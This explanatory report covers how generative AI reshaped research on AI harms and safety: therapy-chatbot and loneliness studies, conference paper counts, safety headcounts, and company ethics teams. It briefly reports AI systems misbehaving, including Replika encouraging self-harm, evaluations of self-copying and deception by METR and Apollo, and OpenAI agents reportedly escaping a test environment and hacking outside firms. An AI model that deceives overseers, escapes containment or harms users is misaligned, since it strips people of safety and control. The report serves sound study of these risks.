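The models responded well to mania but badly to delusions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, none of the models replied that the user was alive, although all of them prompted the user for more. Of the five therapy chatbots, the only one from a dedicated therapy platform did worst, at around 40%.

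Moore and colleagues used only ten messages and sent each one to each commercial chatbot once. They also placed the messages in the middle of real therapy transcripts, which slightly improved the models' responses but may have caused some abrupt changes of subject. The models are now old. Larger models didn't do clearly better than smaller ones, but the Llama 3.1 models did much better than the older Llama 2, so a repeat with newer models might well show further progress.

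Moore and colleagues also argue that therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake, which a chatbot lacks, so a better score alone wouldn't satisfy them. A client who recovered with a chatbot's help might not care that it lacked these things. Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is no care.

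The one randomised trial of a language model as therapist that Moore and colleagues knew of compared a specially trained chatbot with a waiting list. People who talked to the chatbot for four weeks improved more than those who waited. But the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. A supervised chatbot may help people with milder problems and still be dangerous in a crisis, and people in a crisis can open an ordinary chatbot at any time.

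### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Moore and colleagues' experiments involved no real clients. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues recruited 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. A third typed, a third spoke to a neutral voice and a third spoke to a more expressive one. Within each third, some discussed a personal topic every day, some an impersonal one, and some whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

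Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. A holiday or a change of season could also have caused them.

The comparisons between groups are more reliable, but the differences were tiny. At the same amount of use, people who spoke to either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.04 and 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. People revealed more about themselves when they typed than when they spoke, even to the expressive voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, and that users can imagine whatever personality they like behind the text.

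The result that worries people most is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study wasn't an experiment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people talk more. The adjustment doesn't account for someone who becomes lonelier during the study, for example after a breakup in the second week, and talks to ChatGPT more as a result.

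Participants were also unlike the popular image of a person in love with a chatbot. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, about as long as the study asked them to, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, though the researchers published the unflattering results.

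*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that, unlike the previous one, had a control group. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, or a large one that only a few people experience.

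Outside experiments, the evidence is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to lower well-being, through less contact with people. *CoMPASS* (2026) lists several studies that associate companion use with more loneliness, and others in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Talking to a chatbot could comfort someone at first and still leave them lonelier a year later if it replaces their friends, but a four-week study of five-minute chats is too short to test this.

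### How much of the research changed?

The clearest count comes from ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. In *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of its papers for terms about language models and generative AI. The table also includes counts for FAccT and for ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

| Conference | Year | Papers on generative AI or language models |
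| --- | --- | --- |
| ICWSM | 2024 | 14.3% (23 of 161) |
| ICWSM | 2025 | 24.1% (41 of 170) |
| ICWSM | 2026 | 32.8% (61 of 186) |
| FAccT | 2025 | 21% (44 of 206) |
| ACL | Late 2024 | Over 75% |

The share of ICWSM papers matching the search more than doubled in two years. But the search counts any paper that uses the search terms, including papers that only use a language model to sort tweets. ICWSM also publishes a lot of research that isn't about harm.

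The FAccT figure is based on the titles of the archival papers in the 2025 list. It includes every paper whose title names language models, GPT, chatbots or conversational AI, generative AI, AI-generated content, image generation or deepfakes. This is probably an undercount, since it leaves out "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" and "AI Alignment at Your Discretion". It also covers only one year, so it can't show growth. Even allowing generously for vague titles, many FAccT papers were about other things, such as Uber's pay, organ transplants and the surveillance of immigrants.

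The ACL figure, from *LLLMs* (2025), relies on an AI model to identify relevant papers. These methods are too different for a close comparison, but language technology seems to have changed much faster than research on its harms. At the CHI conference, *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) found only 152 relevant papers among 4,077 from 2020 to 2024, although nearly three of those five years came before ChatGPT. Research on teaching reacted quickly. *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice* (2024) found 273 publications on the subject in 2023, up from 38.

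FAccT has kept growing. It received 985 submissions in 2026, up 21% from 2025, and accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Evaluation was the largest subject, with 115 papers. Reviewers suspected that some authors had broken the rules by using generative AI to write their papers, and they had to spend time on these suspicions instead of on the research.

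The people doing the research may have changed as well. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) examined AI papers whose main question was about society. Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars wrote 28.5% of these papers in 2014 and 5.8% in 2024, while computer scientists increasingly took up such questions without such collaborators. Generative AI can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison starts eight years before ChatGPT.

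### What researchers can't see

Anyone with photographs and access to the product could have repeated the audit of face analysis. A harm that develops over months of private conversation is much harder to study, because the conversations belong to the users and the AI companies, and the companies have reduced their own work on bias. Researchers mostly see what people choose to share. One study that *CoMPASS* cites sorted 35,390 excerpts of conversations between 10,149 users and Replika, a companion chatbot, and found harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Researchers can use such a collection to prove that these things happen, but not to measure how often, since nobody outside the company knows how many conversations went well.

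Incident databases have a similar problem. These are public lists of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and their editors depend largely on press reports. Newspapers covered the case of a teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after using a chatbot on Character.ai, for example. But they are unlikely to report on a person who stops seeing friends, or who misses a benefit because a chatbot explained the rules wrongly, and that person may not know what went wrong. The number of entries also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, so it is a poor guide to whether harm is increasing.

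## How did generative AI change research on advanced AI?

AI safety research went from a specialty to a regular part of machine learning within about four years of ChatGPT's release. The fullest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026), covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general work on capabilities. The model labelled 2,328 of them as safety.

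| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over this period, so the share is more informative than the number of papers.

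The language model used to judge the papers seems to have mistaken few ordinary papers for safety research in the early years. If it had mislabelled even 1% of them, it would have found about 27 safety papers in 2019, but it found nine. The later years are harder to check this way, because by 2025 many ordinary papers were about tuning chatbots to people's preferences, and their abstracts can easily sound like safety research. The researchers behind the count call the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics "inherently fuzzy". They also didn't score the papers for relevance to existential risk, because they found language models poor at judging it.

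Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), which means resisting inputs designed to fool a model, and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164) follow. Adversarial robustness was the largest until interpretability passed it in 2023. Only 27 papers are about agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents that MIRI used to work on.

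Only nine of the papers counted are about AI control, although it is a well-known line of safety research. The count leaves out workshops, reports and blog posts, where much of the field's work appears. It measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, so a topic can be important to the safety community and still have few papers in the count.

The closest comparison for fairness research is a keyword search in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The search covers the same three conferences plus FAccT, AIES and AAAI (another large AI conference).

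| Year | Papers on fairness and bias | Papers on security and safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 169 | 285 |
| 2023 | 212 | 276 |
| 2024 | 408 | 521 |
| 2025 | 462 | 641 |

By this measure, fairness research grew slightly faster than safety research after 2022, and both nearly doubled in 2024. But the categories are loose. A paper can count under both, and "security and safety" includes work on protecting ordinary systems from hackers.

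Stanford HAI also reports that papers on responsible AI, a category that includes fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, have made up about 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019. This seems to contradict the larger count, because if safety alone grew from 0.3% to 6.1% by 2025, the broader category should have grown too. The keyword search probably misses many papers that the language model counted, such as papers on alignment training that never mention safety. Some researchers may also have continued similar work and started describing it as safety.

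### How many people do the work?

The number of people working on AI safety is harder to establish. An estimate from September 2025 put it at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from the same person's estimate of about 400 in 2022. By these estimates, technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600, while staff in areas like policy and advocacy grew from about 100 to 500.

The estimator searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, objected that this misses many academics who do the same work outside organisations known for AI safety. The list included 10 people at CHAI, but the researcher thought 18 was closer. The estimator accepted that the total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

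The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the headcount, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The gap could be large. ETO's *AI safety*, from a research tracker at Georgetown University, lists 6,772 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese organisation, compared with 11,829 for the United States. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%. However, ETO defines safety broadly, so many of these articles are on topics the headcount was not meant to cover.

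Other errors inflate the total. The list includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. It also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which most people would place in AI ethics, and it lists Apart Research twice, first with 10 people and then with 40. The missing academics probably outnumber the people wrongly included, so 1,100 is better read as a rough minimum.

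### From imagined agents to real models

Generative AI also changed how researchers run safety experiments. In 2017, a researcher studying agents that game their reward might build a small simulated world and train an agent in it. Researchers can now send requests to a commercial chatbot, or download an open model and retrain it. A student can do some of this work in a few weeks, and a sceptic can repeat it. The experiments on refusal and emergent misalignment required models that were already capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying.

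Generative AI had begun to change research on advanced AI by 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3. ChatGPT made such models familiar to people outside the field and gave companies a commercial reason to study how to control them.

Training on human feedback shows the effect of that commercial interest. The method came from safety research and turned out to be how to make a chatbot people wanted to use. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became standard practice in machine learning. Engineers can use it to make a chatbot's answers more concise, which is product development, but also to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. It is therefore often hard to say whether a paper that improves the method belongs to safety research.

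Stronger models also created demand for people to test them. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center started an evaluation project, led by Beth Barnes, that tested GPT-4 before its release. Among other things, the evaluators tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help. The version they tested was not effective at this. The project became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023.

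Apollo Research, another nonprofit, opened the same year and specialises in studying deception by AI models. Its researchers typically give a model a task and a made-up situation in which lying or evading its overseers would help, then record what it does. In the 2025 headcount, METR had 31 people and Apollo 19, each more than MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

This kind of testing suits a fast-moving field, because an evaluation has little practical use once the company has replaced the model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

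Some people in the field think the new work avoids the original problem. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, point out that much of the community now works on evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations. An evaluation can show that a model deceives people, but someone still has to work out how to build a model that doesn't. Nguyen and Barnett don't say this focus is necessarily a mistake, and neither works on alignment.

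Whether it is a mistake to focus on today's models depends partly on how well methods developed for them will work on more capable systems. Many researchers hope to align current models well enough that these can help align their successors, and so on up to superintelligence. If that works, training a well-behaved chatbot is a first step towards that goal. If much more capable systems fail in new ways, a lot of the current work may not apply to them. Theory about idealised agents was meant to avoid this problem by not depending on any particular model, but it hadn't produced a usable method by the time generative models arrived.

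### What happened to the oldest institutes

MIRI, which had done the most to develop that theory, shifted its main focus from research to policy and communications (MIRI, 2024). It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people know how to make it safe.

MIRI lost faith in its research before ChatGPT was released. In 2017, it had begun a new programme of engineering-heavy alignment research, but in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

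Generative AI made a political plan look possible to MIRI. Some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic about the time left for technical work. But the public and politicians were more willing to discuss extinction than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking people for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than anything else. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* gives the objective as "Shut it Down".

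One staff member dissented in the strategy update. They thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies was needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI did continue some research. A member of its communications team, replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned a new technical governance team and some alignment work, "though much less than before".

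The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, apparently for reasons unrelated to generative AI. In its closing statement, the institute described growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

*FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a passage comparing the institute to a colourful fish that had outgrown its hole, which suggests that a growing organisation has to manage its relations with its surroundings as well as its own staff. Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution, so the detailed explanation comes from the institute's side, and the faculty might tell it differently. But the freeze started two years before ChatGPT, and by the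 time the institute closed, governments were founding their own institutes to study advanced AI.

### Who wrote the new papers?

Most of the growth at conferences came from people outside the organisations that had built the field. The conference count included a search of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers named at least one in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

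With only nine papers, 2019 is a poor baseline, but the results for the other years are similar. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers that could be checked had a connection, including about a third of those from before 2026. The share has therefore roughly halved. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure by only one or two percentage points. The list may also omit some organisations, so some apparent outsiders may have closer ties than it shows.

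Universities are one source of newcomers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Large institutions with no special connection to the safety community also produce much of the research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers under its broad definition, and ranks Tsinghua University in Beijing fifth.

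The older network was growing too. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had a researcher on 107, since company staff often mentor or join projects that other people lead.

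A group of social science PhD students looked at these collaborations more closely. They collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and drew a network linking people who wrote a paper together. The link is weaker when a paper has many authors, so that a company report with a hundred names doesn't dominate the network.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The students then measured each author's "betweenness", which is high if that author is often on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Many of them had moved between a university and a company mid-career.

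Some of this result comes from the method. Someone whose only paper in the collection has five authors is linked to four people who are already linked to each other, so their betweenness is zero. Only people with at least two papers can score higher or show a change of affiliation between papers. A better test would compare people who changed jobs with people who wrote the same number of papers without changing jobs.

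The students also drew a network of institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers each, but elite universities were more central, because the companies' researchers wrote more of their papers with one another. Universities, companies and nonprofits collaborated with one another almost as often as they would by chance. The students concluded that AI safety resembles a "trading zone", where separate institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power without merging.

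The students hand-picked their sample, starting from landmark papers and checking the collection against reading lists from experts in the field, including CHAI's. Readers objected that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that many people who mentor or study in programmes like it list a university as their affiliation. Universities may therefore appear central partly because of how people list their affiliations. The students are considering a larger collection.

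### Is the field still insular?

The growth of AI safety research weakens the complaint that the field is a closed circle of friends who avoid peer review. In 2026, 999 safety papers passed peer review at ICLR and ICML, and most had no visible connection to that circle.

The complaint could still be right, because insiders can choose the questions even if outsiders write most of the papers. Interpretability, the largest subfield at the conferences, is a possible example. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reconstruct what a network computes from its parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for this branch "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and a colleague, Sarah Wiegreffe, more lightheartedly attributed the branch's spread to funders' need for grant recipients and to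 free pizza.

According to Transformer, researchers in language technology also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods.

Insiders may also doubt that the new work helps. In an older discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one commenter gave its argument about a 30% chance of being roughly right. The commenter thought that alignment needed focused attention and that research with other aims would probably do little to solve the core problems. Research on stopping a chatbot from swearing, for example, might count as safety research but not help control a superintelligence.

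If the commenter is right, the part of the field that matters most for existential risk may still be small. But insiders can also use this argument to dismiss work by anyone who doesn't share their view of the core problems. The field's critics would say this is what they mean by insularity. A fair test would be whether insiders cite and build on outsiders' papers, which neither the conference count nor the co-authorship study measured.

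### How much of the growth was due to ChatGPT?

Research on AI safety was already growing before ChatGPT. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* cites ETO figures showing that annual safety publications rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, from about 1,800 to over 7,000. ChatGPT came out only in the last month or so of that period. ETO's definition of safety includes ethics and robustness, so the figures are weak evidence about research on advanced AI in particular.

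The number of technical staff was increasing too. In 2022, the person who later counted 1,100 FTEs fitted a curve to the growth so far, and it predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. The later count was 620. More than half of the increase from about 300 would therefore have been expected from the earlier trend, and some of the rest may come from a more thorough search.

Conference papers departed much further from their earlier trend. Safety's share of them nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about 4% in 2026. Starting the trend in 2020, to avoid relying on the nine papers from 2019, gives a projection of under 2%. The actual share was 8.3%, so growth accelerated after 2022.

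The sharpest rise came in 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release. This delay is about what one would expect, because researchers needed time to change subject, run experiments and get through review. ICLR had also stopped taking submissions for its 2023 conference in September 2022, before the release, so the 2024 conferences were the first for which all three submission deadlines fell well after it.

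OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the same months, Meta's Llama models gave researchers capable systems they could inspect and retrain, well-known scientists began to warn publicly about extinction, and governments started to spend money on the subject. ChatGPT probably encouraged some of this, but Meta was already building language models, and Llama may have influenced some 2024 papers on jailbreaking and interpretability more than ChatGPT did.

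The evidence for ChatGPT's influence is stronger in policy. Non-technical staff grew about fivefold between the two headcounts, and growth sped up around 2023, although a straight line fits the longer record well. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. MIRI also gave the public's changed attitude as a reason for its turn to policy, and mentioned ChatGPT specifically.

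Papers on fairness and bias nearly doubled in 2024, as did papers on security and safety. A common cause seems more likely than the influence of the safety community's own donors and recruiters, which would have given fairness researchers little reason to publish more. The spread of generative AI is the obvious candidate, since it gave both groups of researchers the same new systems to study.

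## Can researchers inside AI companies study their employers' harms?

AI companies hold conversations, complaints and internal test results that outside researchers mostly can't see. But an employee who studies those records may find something that the company would rather not publish or that would delay a launch. Between 2020 and 2024, four large companies had teams doing some version of this work, and each team either lost its leaders or broke up.

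| Team | Job | Power | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Ethical AI | Research on the social effects of AI | Could publish, after company review | Lost both leaders in 2020 and 2021, but continued |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Helping designers apply the company's AI principles | Could advise product teams | Laid off in March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Tools and tests for problems such as bias | Could advise product teams | Split up in November 2023 |
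| OpenAI, Superalignment | Methods for controlling AI smarter than people | Had a promised share of computing power | Disbanded in May 2024 |

Nothing public suggests that any of the four could stop a launch.

### How the four teams ended

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's team, and Timnit Gebru joined in 2018 to lead it with her. Google was paying them to publish research that could embarrass the company. The arrangement worked until they helped write "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the kind of model Google was building. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it was accepting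 her resignation immediately, citing her email to colleagues as a reason not to wait. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had gone to internal review a day before the conference deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The second complaint has some merit, since Google researchers later disputed the paper's carbon figure in detail. But conferences have their own reviewers to catch such gaps, and FAccT accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his own papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

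More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021, Google also fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. It then put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a larger group for responsible AI. Work on the subject therefore continued at Google after both of the team's leaders had gone.

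Gebru opened an institute, DAIR, a year to the day after leaving Google, with money from charitable foundations. DAIR's researchers don't need a company's permission to publish, but they can't look inside Google's models. They have chosen projects that depend less on such access. One used satellite images to study segregation in South Africa, and another helped data workers investigate and write about their own working conditions.

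Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left seven, and the company laid them off the following March. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that a senior manager had told the team about heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The team had warned that an image generator could hurt artists' incomes and had suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Former employees said Microsoft began testing the product publicly without blocking those requests.

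Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff elsewhere and still had a separate office that wrote its rules. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. But the people it laid off had worked directly with designers to figure out what a general rule meant for a specific product.

At Meta, the trouble had started with what the Responsible AI team was assigned to study. In 2021, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that the team had concentrated on bias, while the company's leaders had little interest in work on how its drive for user engagement spread misinformation. The company, then called Facebook, disputed this. When Meta split up the team in 2023, it moved most of the members to its generative AI group and said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The move has some merit because specialists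 who work beside engineers hear about a model before it's finished, but they then report to someone whose job is to release it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team came from AI safety rather than AI ethics. The company announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman AI. People would have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, so the team studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed language tasks at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do when trained on correct answers.

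OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, spread over four years. Because the promise was tied to that date, the team's share would fall to 5% of the total if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had never delivered even the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike, who resigned that month just after Sutskever, wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

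At Microsoft and OpenAI, the problem seems to have been that a team with no product had to compete with teams that had one. The theory that companies hire critics for show and get rid of them when they criticise fits Google best. It fits OpenAI badly, because Sutskever was a co-founder and the company needed alignment to work. Much of the evidence comes from people who left unhappy or from anonymous sources, so it probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than a full record would.

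### What do the companies publish?

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. One way to check is to look at the research companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from a public database, and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

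Strauss and colleagues searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", which cut the collection roughly in half. They then used a language model to select the remaining papers that were about safety or reliability, leaving 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, or 1,178 in total. A model also classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of eight categories, such as alignment, ethics and bias, or privacy and security. For most results, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half for OpenAI.

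The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, and output in both accelerated. Most of this is pre-deployment research, which studies models before release. Companies paid little attention to post-deployment research, which studies what happens once people use them. Their interest in bias had faded, and Strauss and colleagues write that the subject "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

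Taken literally, that claim goes too far. The study leaves out system cards, which often include tests for bias. It also put each paper in just one category, so a new test for racial bias might count only as testing. Universities share some of the preference for laboratory work. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with deployed systems. The split was similar for companies and universities.

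The study's best-known figures come from a separate keyword search for high-risk uses and problems. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. These are shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, so they don't measure how much of the companies' safety research deals with real-world problems. The table shows six of the eight subjects.

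| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, such as hallucination | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Influence on behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, but gave misinformation only about a third of the universities' share. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, while misinformation mostly hurts other people, so this is roughly what we would expect if commercial interests influence the choice of subject. However, the numbers are small and some of the keywords are odd. The search for influence on behaviour included "reward hacking", which is usually a problem in training, but not "loneliness" or "companion".

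Strauss and colleagues also didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, so they undercount Meta's research. More importantly, they can count only what companies publish. Several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back from competitors. A company that publishes less bias research may have stopped doing it, or may have moved the work into a product team and kept the results private.

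Companies have published more about real use since the study's cutoff in March 2025. For a paper that September, which was more about use than harm, OpenAI researchers and outside economists used software to classify over a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that most messages had nothing to do with work. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate and could not check it.

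In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or values, or push them into actions they would regret. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to rate conversations with more potential for these effects more highly. That finding is awkward for Anthropic, which trains its models on what users like, and its publication suggests that the company did not want only flattering research.

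### The letter and the resignations of 2026

Until 2026, most public protest from inside the companies came from individuals or small groups. On 28 July that year, employees of several leading developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

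The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They reasoned that AI may soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder describes them as asking for the ability to brake if necessary, and adds that they disagreed among themselves.

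A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language.

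A letter that the boss has signed is weak evidence of dissent, but this one does show that worry about losing control of AI was common and respectable inside these companies by mid-2026. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared consequences at work or didn't want strangers to contact them.

AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. A week later, AFP (2026) reported that workers at major companies had resigned with warnings about threats to human life. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken",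 and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

A handful of resignations can't show what most safety staff think, because decisions to stay don't make news. Coxon's description of his former colleagues may be more informative. He told *Time* that many had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

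### Should a worried researcher stay?

In an open letter in Transformer on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) told AI company employees that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave. He argued mainly that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also thought that the companies' leaders talk about the danger but act as though they have no choice. Bengio admitted that he had once dismissed warnings about his own field because he wanted to continue work he loved, and he suspected that others were doing the same.

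Bengio conceded the best argument for staying, that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Outsiders can audit a product on sale or retrain an open model. But finding out whether an unreleased model is hiding its abilities, or whether a change in training made it less honest, usually requires working for the company that built it.

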